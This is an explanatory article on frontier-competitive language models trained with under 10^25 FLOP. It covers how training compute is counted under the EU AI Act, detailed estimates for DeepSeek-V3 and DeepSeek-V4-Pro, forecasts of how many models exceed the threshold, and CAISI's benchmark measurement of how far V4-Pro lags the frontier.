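# Frontier-competitive language models trained with under 10^25 FLOP

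## Training compute and the 10^25 FLOP line

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its behaviour depends on a very long list of numbers, called parameters, which start out more or less random. Training adjusts them until the predictions are good, which takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. One addition or multiplication of two numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total used to produce a model is its training compute. Lawmakers are interested in training compute because it is a rough guide to what a model can do. The European Union's AI Act attaches special duties to models whose training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), and American politicians and companies are now arguing over whether to use the same number.

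Some strong models were trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. The best known is DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a third of that amount, and performs nearly as well as systems that cost far more to train. Such models matter for any law that uses 10^25 FLOP as a threshold, especially one that would ban training above it.

### Counting the operations

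FLOP here means the total number of operations in a training run, while a chip's speed is measured in operations per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip with a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. A single A100 would need about a thousand years to reach 10^25 FLOP, and a thousand of them would need about a year. In practice it would take longer, since no training run keeps its chips at peak speed.

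Models process text in tokens, units that are usually a word or part of a word. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts each parameter slightly to make the actual next token more probable, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Post-training follows, and includes fine-tuning on examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to success. In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that fine-tuning typically uses around 1% as much compute as pretraining. The highest figure they knew of, excluding a small robotics model, was about 14%. These estimates predate the large reinforcement learning runs of recent years, so they are probably too low for today's models.

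For pretraining there is a handy rule:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

The factor of 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. In the forward pass, the model multiplies a parameter *w* by an incoming number *x* and adds the product to a running sum. In the backward pass, the algorithm calculates how the prediction error would change if *w* were slightly different, so that it can adjust *w*. It does the same for *x*, so that it can carry the correction back to the layer that produced *x*. Each of these two calculations takes one multiplication and one addition.

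The rule is an approximation that leaves out some smaller amounts of computation, such as the comparisons between tokens in a long text. It counts only "active" parameters because some models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token. In a dense model, all parameters are active.

Suppose a hypothetical dense model with 2 billion parameters is trained on 50 billion tokens. Each token requires 4 billion operations in the forward pass and 8 billion in the backward pass, so the full training run takes 6 × 10^20 FLOP. One A100 running at peak speed would take a little over three weeks to do this. The 10^25 FLOP line is almost 17,000 times higher.

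The rule can also estimate the length of a model's training text from its compute and parameter count. *Models over 1e25 FLOP*, a list of the largest training runs kept by the research group Epoch AI, puts Meta's dense model Llama 3.1-405B at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Dividing that by 6 and by the model's 405 billion parameters gives about 15.6 trillion tokens of training text.

### What more compute buys

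Researchers score pretraining by its loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen before. If the model gives the right next token a probability of one in eight, the loss on that token is the logarithm of 8, about 2.1; a probability of one in two brings it down to 0.7. (Perplexity, a term that turns up in the same discussions, is the same measurement with the logarithm undone: 8 and 2.)

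Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to training runs of many different sizes, that describe how loss falls as runs grow. *Scaling laws as governance clocks* gives the exponents that Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020, about 0.076 for parameters and 0.095 for tokens. With those values, ten times the parameters lowers the loss by about 16% if the model has enough text, and ten times the text lowers it by about 20% if the model is big enough to use it. These reductions are small for a tenfold increase, but they are predictable enough that a developer can estimate the loss of a very large run from a series of small ones. Lower loss tends to go with better performance on tasks people care about.

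For a fixed amount of compute, parameters and tokens trade off against each other, since doubling one means halving the other. A model that is too large for its compute budget is trained on too little text, and one that is too small lacks the capacity to learn from all of its text, so the best balance is somewhere in between. Kaplan and colleagues thought it favored big models and comparatively little text. OpenAI's GPT-3 fit that pattern, with 175 billion parameters and only 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 tokens per parameter. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues corrected this in work on a model called Chinchilla, finding that parameters and tokens should grow in proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter.

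The correction makes a large difference to the kind of model that 10^25 FLOP would train. A dense model with GPT-3's ratio of tokens to parameters reaches the line with nearly a trillion parameters and 1.7 trillion tokens. A model with Chinchilla's ratio reaches it with about 290 billion parameters and 5.8 trillion tokens, and should be better for the same amount of compute.

A scaling law holds for one training recipe at a time, and the same compute gives a different loss under a different recipe. Outsiders can't easily tell how much recipes have improved, because developers usually make their runs larger and their methods better at the same time, and publish little about either. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines figures that OpenAI released for 13 of its models, all measured on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's code. The logarithm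 of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. This trend cannot by itself separate the effect of more compute from that of better methods, but a sevenfold change of pace is a reason not to treat any number of FLOP as a fixed level of ability.

### The number in European law

The European Commission's *Article 51* classifies a general-purpose model as one "with systemic risk" under the AI Act if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission designates it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

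A model over the 10^25 FLOP line is only presumed to present a systemic risk. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), its provider can contest the classification by showing, from the model's capabilities, that it does not present such a risk. The Commission can also designate models below the line. The annex that guides its designations, reprinted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users among the criteria. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the market, regardless of its training compute.

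The Act's 10^25 FLOP line seems to have been chosen to capture the frontier models of 2023. The Act defines high-impact capabilities, in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. When the EU's negotiators settled the Act in December 2023, the most advanced models were GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Epoch AI estimates that they were trained with 2.1 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which puts both just above the line.

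The frontier has since moved, though people disagree about how far. On 30 November 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that a proposed American cutoff at 10^25 would burden smaller developers. He put the leading models at around 10^27, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Four days later Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, some of them considerably less, and that these included models that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Both men could be right, since "most" leaves room for a few very large runs, but McCandlish's figure deserves more weight because he was describing his own company's training runs. Anthropic had earlier backed a Californian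 law with a threshold of 10^26, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25.

### Thresholds and caps

The AI Act sets no limit on training compute, but a provider that trains a model with more than 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by evaluating models, restricting their market access and fining providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

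A compute threshold like this one is a level above which duties apply, while a cap is a level above which training is forbidden. Heim and Koessler defend thresholds only as a first filter. Training compute is easy to calculate, developers can estimate it before a run begins, and outsiders such as the companies that rent out the chips can check it. But they also call it a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk, so they want it to determine which models regulators examine, and the examination to determine most of what happens next. Some mistakes are tolerable in a filter. If it catches a harmless model, the developer has to do unnecessary paperwork and testing, and if it misses a dangerous one, the Commission can still designate it. A cap has no later step to correct its mistakes, so it prevents harmless models above it from being trained and leaves dangerous ones below it legal.

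People who propose caps generally doubt that an examination can reliably show whether a very capable model is safe, or that anyone could control such a model once it exists. They therefore want to stop before training, when compute is one of the few things an inspector can measure. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a related proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that laboratories adopt common limits and cross each one only when their ability to understand and monitor their models has reached a set milestone. Those limits would be voluntary and based on pretraining loss and other measurements rather than on FLOP alone.

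### How many models are above the line

Epoch AI lists 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP, and 22 more that are probably below it but might not be. The newest entries date from mid-2025, so the true number at the end of 2026 is almost certainly higher.

The count of 33 is also less certain than it looks. Epoch AI rates only nine of its estimates as high-precision, mostly because the developer published the parameter count and the size of the training text. One of those nine, Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, was still in training. Another 14 estimates are low-precision and ten are speculative. For several closed models, Epoch AI had to infer compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

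Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts how many models will exceed 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. It projects that the world's total AI compute will grow about fourfold a year and allocates a share of it to training released models. It then divides that share between large and small runs in the proportions of 2017 to 2023. Starting from about 30 models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025, it forecasts 165 by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306, and a median of 81 above 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses a similar method for 10^26 FLOP. It projects about 30 models above that level at the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, with a 2030 range of 60 to 500 depending on investment and how many companies compete at the top.

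Both forecasts assume that the largest training runs keep growing at roughly the historical rate. McCandlish's disclosure suggests that at least one leading company has needed less compute than outsiders supposed, which is a reason to lower the 10^26 figures slightly. It is a much weaker reason to lower the 10^25 figures, because a model can use far less than 10^26 FLOP and still exceed 10^25.

Kumar and Manning also forecast how many models a moving threshold would cover. If the threshold were always set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far, a median of 14 to 16 new models would exceed it each year, with no strong trend. Nearly all the growth in the number of models above 10^25 FLOP therefore comes from keeping the threshold fixed. It covered a handful of the most advanced models in 2023 but will cover a large and varied group by 2028.

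The 10^25 FLOP line also may not reliably separate stronger models from weaker ones, because some models perform as well as others trained with much more compute. Epoch AI found examples when it tested its method of estimating training compute from benchmark scores on models whose compute was known. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B was trained with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but it scored like a model above the line, at 1.5 × 10^25. DeepSeek-V2, the predecessor of DeepSeek-V3, was trained with 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP and scored like a model trained with more than four times as much.

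## Which models fall below the line, and how that is counted

There are two ways to estimate a model's training compute. One calculates the number of operations from the model's design and the length of its training text. The other calculates it from how many chips ran, for how long and how fast. DeepSeek published enough about DeepSeek-V3 for outsiders to try both.

### DeepSeek-V3, counted twice

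DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts, a design that sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, so that most of the model sits idle for any one token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and its pretraining text ran to 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule from the previous section then gives:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

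Mistakenly counting all 671 billion parameters, instead of only the active ones, would give 6 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the threshold.

The rule leaves out attention, the step that compares each token with the ones before it. A fuller count by DeepSeek's engineers, in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), puts the model at about 250 billion FLOP per token for texts of 4,096 tokens, where the rule gives 222 billion. Over the whole training text, that makes 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, 13% more than the rule gives. The rule can also overestimate. For a dense model with 72 billion parameters, it gives 432 billion FLOP per token, while DeepSeek's engineers count 394 billion. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which uses such counts to estimate the emissions from training, puts the multiplier typically between 5 and 8. For DeepSeek-V3, that range gives 2.7 to 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the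 line.

The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves. DeepSeek reports 2.664 million chip-hours of pretraining on the Nvidia H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. The H800's peak speed is about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At full speed, the chips would have performed 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP in that time. The operation count of 3.3 × 10^24 therefore implies a utilisation of about 35%, and the fuller count of 3.7 × 10^24 implies 39%, both of which are ordinary for a large run.

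This only shows that DeepSeek's figures are plausible, since the utilisation was calculated from the operation count. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) offers a better check because it starts from general formulas. It predicts 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours for a model of this design, and DeepSeek reported 2.8 million chip-hours for all stages. The parameters, tokens and hours all come from DeepSeek, so the agreement shows that its account is consistent but does not independently verify it.

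The two methods can disagree badly when the utilisation is a guess, and the choice of peak speed is another source of error. Much of the arithmetic in DeepSeek-V3's training used 8-bit numbers, which an H800 handles twice as fast as 16-bit ones. With the 8-bit peak speed and the 50% utilisation that the European Commission uses in its worked examples, the same chip-hours give 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is almost three times the operation count and only 5% below the line.

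Chips also do work that an operation count leaves out. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during the forward pass and recalculate them during the backward pass. The Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute*, guidance from an association of leading AI companies, recommends excluding this repeated work, although it takes up chip time. The same guidance calls operation counting the more precise method, and Epoch AI's *Estimation* also favours it wherever a developer has published enough detail, because hardware estimates usually need an assumption about utilisation.

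### The models below the line

The table applies the rule to selected open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The estimates use the developers' published figures and cover pretraining only.

| Model | Released | Active parameters (billions) | Training tokens (trillions) | Estimated compute (10^24 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 72 (dense) | 18 | 7.8 |
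| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 70 (dense) | over 15 | over 6.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 | 14.8 | 3.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 17 | about 40 | 4.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 17 | about 22 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | April 2025 | 22 | 36 | 4.8 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 32 | 15.5 | 3.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 32 | 15.5, then about 15 more | 5.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | February 2026 | 17 | unknown | cannot be computed |
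| GLM-5 | early 2026 | 40 | 28.5 | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | April 2026 | 13 | 32 | 2.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 49 | 33 | 9.7 |

Qwen models come from Alibaba, Llama from Meta, Kimi from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and GLM from Zhipu AI. The figure for Qwen2.5-72B agrees with Epoch AI's estimate.

Total parameter count is a poor guide to whether a model falls below the line. Llama 4 Maverick has 400 billion parameters, more than five times as many as Qwen2.5-72B, but took less than a third of the compute to train. A later release doesn't always mean more compute either, since DeepSeek-V4-Flash came out 16 months after DeepSeek-V3 and took about a quarter less.

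A model can sometimes be placed below the line even without a token count. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), a study of benchmark scores, lists Qwen3.5-397B as having 17 billion active parameters. A model with that many active parameters needs 98 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, nearly three times as many as Alibaba used for Qwen3. Qwen3.5 is therefore almost certainly below the line, though nobody outside Alibaba can say how far.

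### What the European Commission counts

The AI Act refers to the "cumulative" compute used for training, which includes more than pretraining. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain in an annex that, as a general principle, a provider has to count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. This includes all compute used to directly update the parameters, so fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count in full.

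The compute used to make synthetic data, which is training text written by a model, also counts if the text is not publicly accessible. The provider must include the forward passes that produced text it later discarded. If a developer generates 100 answers to a question and trains on the best ten, all 100 count, because the developer needed all of them to find the ten. Generating publicly accessible synthetic text does not count, since a provider may be unable to tell it from other public text. The annex does not discuss reinforcement learning separately, but the attempts a model makes during it seem to fall under the same rule, because they are also private text used to train the model.

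A developer that starts from existing parameters, or merges several models into one, has to count the compute that went into the earlier models. Moonshot made Kimi K2.5 by training Kimi K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens. That stage alone took about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, and the table gives the cumulative figure of 5.9 × 10^24. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) describes the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, so its total has to include all the compute Moonshot used for K3.

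*Beyond Training* (2026) cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who identified four ways around the threshold: fine-tuning a smaller pretrained model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using extra compute when the model answers questions. The lineage rule covers the first three to the extent that they reuse trained parameters. It does not cover the fourth, because the Act's threshold excludes compute that a model uses after training.

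A provider may leave out several other things:

- evaluation and safety testing that do nothing to improve the model
- research whose only product is what the staff learned from it, including failed experiments with synthetic data
- recomputation to save memory
- the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers in reinforcement learning
- the training of a teacher in distillation, where one model learns from another's outputs (whether a teacher's compute ought to count is a separate dispute).

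The annex has no entry for failed training runs. A provider could reasonably omit an abandoned run, because it contributes nothing to the final parameters and so most resembles research that only informed the staff. The same reasoning applies to training steps discarded when a developer restarts a faulty run from an earlier checkpoint. DeepSeek's figure of 2.788 million chip-hours for V3 likewise excludes earlier research and trial runs. However, the developer decides which runs to call exploratory, and an outsider would have trouble disproving that label.

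Numerical precision doesn't affect the legal count, so an operation on 8-bit or 4-bit numbers counts as one operation, just like an operation on 16-bit numbers. Training in 8-bit arithmetic can save DeepSeek chip time and money, but it doesn't lower a model's count. DeepSeek compares the compute needed to run its models in "equivalent FP8 FLOPs", which convert everything to 8-bit operations, but under the guidelines a provider could not use that conversion for its training compute.

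Providers can choose either method, as long as they judge their estimate to be accurate to within 30%. For most models in the table an error of that size wouldn't matter. The exceptions are Qwen2.5-72B, which would just cross the line if the true figure were 30% higher, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

### A developer does the sum

Thomson Reuters has published this kind of accounting for one of its own models. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B further, mainly for work in law, tax and journalism, and applied the Commission's hardware formula to each stage. The largest stage, continued pretraining, used 128 Nvidia B200 chips for almost 12 days. At a peak speed of 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second per chip and 85% utilisation, that comes to 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

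Two stages of reinforcement learning added about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP. The language models that graded answers during those stages ran on another 32 chips and used 2.6 × 10^22, and training on pairs of better and worse answers took about 5 × 10^21. The total is 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a twentieth of the 10^25 line. Including the graders was the careful choice, because the guidelines exempt training reward models but don't mention running them.

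The utilisation figures are the weak part of the estimate. Chen and colleagues measured them on a smaller sibling model and applied them to the larger one, and the measurements for reinforcement learning varied by 16 to 19 percentage points either way. Their 85% for continued pretraining is also remarkably high. *EngGPT2* (2026), which makes the same calculation for the AI Act for a much smaller model, reports an average of 21% in pretraining and well under 10% in post-training. At 21%, the estimate for Thomson's continued pretraining would fall from 2.5 × 10^23 to about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. The two projects used different chips and software, so both figures may be right, but the compute estimate for each stage is proportional to the utilisation assumed. Overestimating utilisation is at least safer for a company that wants to show it is under a threshold, because it raises the compute estimate.

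A larger gap in the accounting is that Chen and colleagues do not add the compute Alibaba spent on Qwen3.5, although the rule on existing parameters appears to require it. If Alibaba used 36 trillion tokens, as it did for Qwen3, the base model took about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, eight times the compute Thomson Reuters used afterwards. The cumulative total would then be about 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP, which is still well under the line but about nine times the published number.

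### DeepSeek-V4-Pro

For DeepSeek-V4-Pro these details decide the answer. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, gives the model 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and 33 trillion tokens of pretraining:

6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's estimated training compute is 3 × 10^23 FLOP, or 3%, below the line. Rounding in the parameter and token counts can't close that gap, since 49.5 billion parameters and 33.5 trillion tokens would still give 9.95 × 10^24. But using a multiplier of 6.2 instead of 6 would close it. Even good disclosure might not show which side of the line the model is on. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers reveal about pretraining, uses a standard under which they should report compute to one significant figure, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's estimate would then round to 1 × 10^25.

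The first addition is the compute used by attention. If attention used as much compute relative to the rest of the model as it did in DeepSeek-V3, the total would be 1.09 × 10^25 FLOP. But DeepSeek redesigned attention to use less compute, so the amount has to be recalculated.

Nearly all of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 61 layers alternate between two attention designs. One merges the stored information about every 4 earlier tokens into a single entry, and the other does so for every 128. Both also attend to the latest 128 tokens individually. DeepSeek began training the model on texts of about 4,000 tokens, where an average token has about 2,000 tokens before it. Such a token therefore attends to roughly 640 entries in a layer of the first design (512 merged and 128 individual) and 144 in a layer of the second.

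In each layer, 128 attention heads work in parallel on lists of 512 numbers. Comparing a token with one entry takes two operations per number, and using the result takes another two, or about 262,000 operations per entry across all the heads. The backward pass adds twice as many operations again. Over all the layers, the total is roughly 18 billion FLOP per token, on top of the 294 billion from the rule. Across 33 trillion tokens, this adds 6 × 10^23 FLOP, twice the gap between the rule's estimate and 10^25. The same calculation for DeepSeek-V3 gives a total of about 253 billion FLOP per token, close to the 250 billion that Zhao and colleagues published.

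That estimate could be too high. DeepSeek packs several documents into one training text and stops the model from comparing tokens across documents, so each token in a short document is compared with fewer earlier tokens. If the software skips all the blocked comparisons, attention might add as little as 2 × 10^23 FLOP. On the other hand, DeepSeek later lengthened the texts to 16,000, 64,000 and then a million tokens, which increases the compute attention needs.

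The 49 billion active parameters appear to include about 0.9 billion in the table that converts each incoming token into numbers. The model looks these up without multiplying by them, so excluding them lowers the total slightly, by about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

Multi-token prediction adds about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly more than the gap. During training, an extra module learns to predict one token further ahead than usual. Its own layer and its second pass through the model's output stage together add about 1.8 billion active parameters. This compute counts because it all goes into updating parameters.

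| Part of pretraining | Estimate (10^24 FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 6 × active parameters × tokens | 9.7 |
| Input table, looked up and not multiplied | −0.18 |
| Attention, at about 4,000 tokens per text | +0.2 to +0.6 |
| Multi-token prediction | +0.35 |
| Total | 10.1 to 10.5 |

On these estimates, pretraining alone probably puts DeepSeek-V4-Pro over the 10^25 FLOP line. However, the bottom of the range would fall to about 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP if DeepSeek had rounded up both of its published figures.

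Post-training makes crossing the 10^25 FLOP line more likely. DeepSeek first trained specialist models for fields such as mathematics, coding and instruction following, using fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. It then combined them by distillation, training the final model to bring its predictions closer to the specialists' on answers the final model had written itself.

The guidelines apparently exempt the specialists' training, because they served as teachers. The final model's own training counts, and on a natural reading, so does the compute used to generate its answers and run the teachers over them. Each token takes about 490 billion FLOP if the model generates it, one teacher of the same size checks it, and the model then learns from it. About 600 billion such tokens would close the gap, even if attention and multi-token prediction added no compute.

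It is unclear whether DeepSeek used that many, but smaller efforts have come close to the same amount of compute. Chen and colleagues put Thomson's post-training at about 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP, on a model with 17 billion active parameters and using no more than 256 chips at a time. The same post-training on a model with 49 billion active parameters would take about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, twice the gap. Chen and colleagues' high utilisation figures may inflate this estimate, but even half as much compute would close the gap.

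Private synthetic data could also push a model's total over 10^25 FLOP. A model with 49 billion active parameters uses about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to generate three trillion tokens, less than a tenth of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining text.

The most likely total is therefore slightly above 10^25 FLOP, although the usual rule gives a figure slightly below it. DeepSeek could still report 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 3% below 10^25, because the Commission asks only for accuracy within 30%.

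## What "frontier-competitive" means and how close these models come

DeepSeek-V4-Pro took close to 10^25 FLOP to train by any method of counting. Estimates of its capability vary much more, depending on who tests it and which tests they use. DeepSeek places it three to six months behind the best models on reasoning, while the US government's testing centre places it about eight months behind overall. It does about as well in mathematics as some models that easily beat it at hacking exercises.

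People use "frontier-competitive" for at least four claims. The weakest is that a model scores as well as the leading models on benchmarks its developer chose to publish. A developer can leave out tests on which the model does badly, and many well-known tests are public, so their questions may end up in the training text. A stronger claim is that the model scores as well on held-out tests, whose questions the developer has not seen. A third is that the model is as good today as the best public model was some months ago. The fourth, which may be the only one a customer cares about, is that the model is as useful at work. That also depends on its price, how well it handles long tasks and how often it makes things up.

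A model can satisfy one of these and fail another. V4-Pro scores within five points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a test of scientific reasoning but 34 points below it on a private test of software engineering. A lag of a few months can mean a small or large difference in ability, depending on how fast the leading models are improving. A model that trails on every test can still be the better choice for a job it does well enough at a tenth of the price.

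The most informative way to call a model frontier-competitive is to state how many months it lags behind the frontier on held-out tests. People can still disagree about whether eight months is close, but they will be judging the same figure.

### DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024

DeepSeek-V3's reputation comes mostly from benchmarks chosen by its developer. DeepSeek's technical report compared the model with OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, among others. The table gives the percentage of questions or tasks each model solved.

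| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1-405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 75.9 | 72.6 | 78.0 | 73.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 59.1 | 49.9 | 65.0 | 51.1 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 90.2 | 74.6 | 78.3 | 73.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 42.0 | 38.8 | 50.8 | 24.5 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 24.9 | 38.2 | 28.4 | 17.1 |

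On these figures V3, which was trained with 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, was at least level with GPT-4o except at recalling facts, and somewhat behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet except at mathematics. It had caught up with the best ordinary chat models, but the frontier was moving to models trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI had released a preview of one, o1, in September 2024, and DeepSeek left it out of the comparison. An internal Anthropic index that combines many benchmarks puts GPT-4o at 127 and o1 at 142.5, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

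Llama 3.1-405B is the most useful comparison in the table because Meta published enough for a good estimate of its training compute. It took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, between 11 and 12 times as much as V3, yet V3 scored higher on all five tests. The figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, is only a guess that starts from an indirect remark about cost by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It implies a ratio of about 12 as well, but this is much less certain.

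### DeepSeek's own account of V4-Pro

DeepSeek released a preview of V4-Pro in April 2026. Its paper, *DeepSeek-V4*, reports that the model, at its highest reasoning effort, beats GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro on standard reasoning benchmarks and falls marginally short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The estimate of three to six months comes from this comparison, so it applies only to reasoning.

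DeepSeek's other reported results are mixed. V4-Pro beat Gemini 3.1 Pro on academic tests with very long texts but trailed it on tests of knowledge. On public benchmarks for agents, which use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, it matched the best open-weight models and was slightly worse than the best closed ones. In DeepSeek's internal agent tests, it did better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 and came close to Claude Opus 4.5. The much smaller V4-Flash, trained with about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, matched GPT-5.2 on reasoning when DeepSeek let it think for longer, but did worse on knowledge and on the hardest agent tasks.

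### How CAISI measured the lag

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, ran V4-Pro on nine benchmarks in April 2026 and published the results on 1 May. Two were held out. One was PortBench, CAISI's own test, in which a model rewrites a command-line tool in another programming language. The other was a restricted set of puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning.

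Averaging percentages across such different tests would be crude, because five points on an easy test and five points on a hard one mean different things. CAISI instead borrowed a method from school testing, item response theory, which estimates the ability of each pupil and the difficulty of each question together. Here the pupils are AI models. Model *i* has an ability θᵢ, task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

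pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

The chance of success is 50% when ability equals difficulty, rising towards 100% as ability exceeds difficulty and falling towards zero as ability drops below it. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fitted the full set of results from 35 models and 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to each of five domains.

Under this formula, a model's odds of success, meaning its chance of solving a task divided by its chance of failing it, equal e^(θᵢ − δⱼ). When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their abilities. CAISI reports ability on a scale where each additional 200 points triples the odds.

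| Domain | Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| Software engineering | SWE-bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| | PortBench (held out) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | 79% | 63% | no score | 46% |
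| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| All | Estimated ability | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

GPT-5.5 is 460 points above V4-Pro. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12 times V4-Pro's (3^2.3). If V4-Pro has a 10% chance of solving a task, the formula gives GPT-5.5 a 58% chance. When V4-Pro's chance is 50%, GPT-5.5's is 93%, and when V4-Pro's is 90%, GPT-5.5's is 99%. The difference therefore shows up mostly on hard tasks, and a developer who reports mostly easy ones will make it look small.

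The odds ratio on a whole benchmark is also smaller than 12 to 1, because averaging over easy and hard tasks reduces it. Suppose V4-Pro has a 10% chance of solving each task in one half of a benchmark and a 90% chance in the other half, for an average of 50%. GPT-5.5, with about 12 times the odds on each task, averages 79%, so the odds calculated from the averages differ by less than a factor of four. The actual ARC-AGI-2 results are similar, at 46% for V4-Pro and 79% for GPT-5.5.

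### What is behind the eight months

A single ability score describes V4-Pro poorly because the model is stronger in some areas than in others. GPT-5.5 is far ahead of it on the cyber tasks, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, but leads by only five points on FrontierScience and ties with it on one of the mathematics contests. The mathematics results are weak evidence that the models are equal, because scores in the high nineties can't separate strong models. FrontierScience is better evidence, because models can still score higher on it and V4-Pro slightly outscored Claude Opus 4.6.

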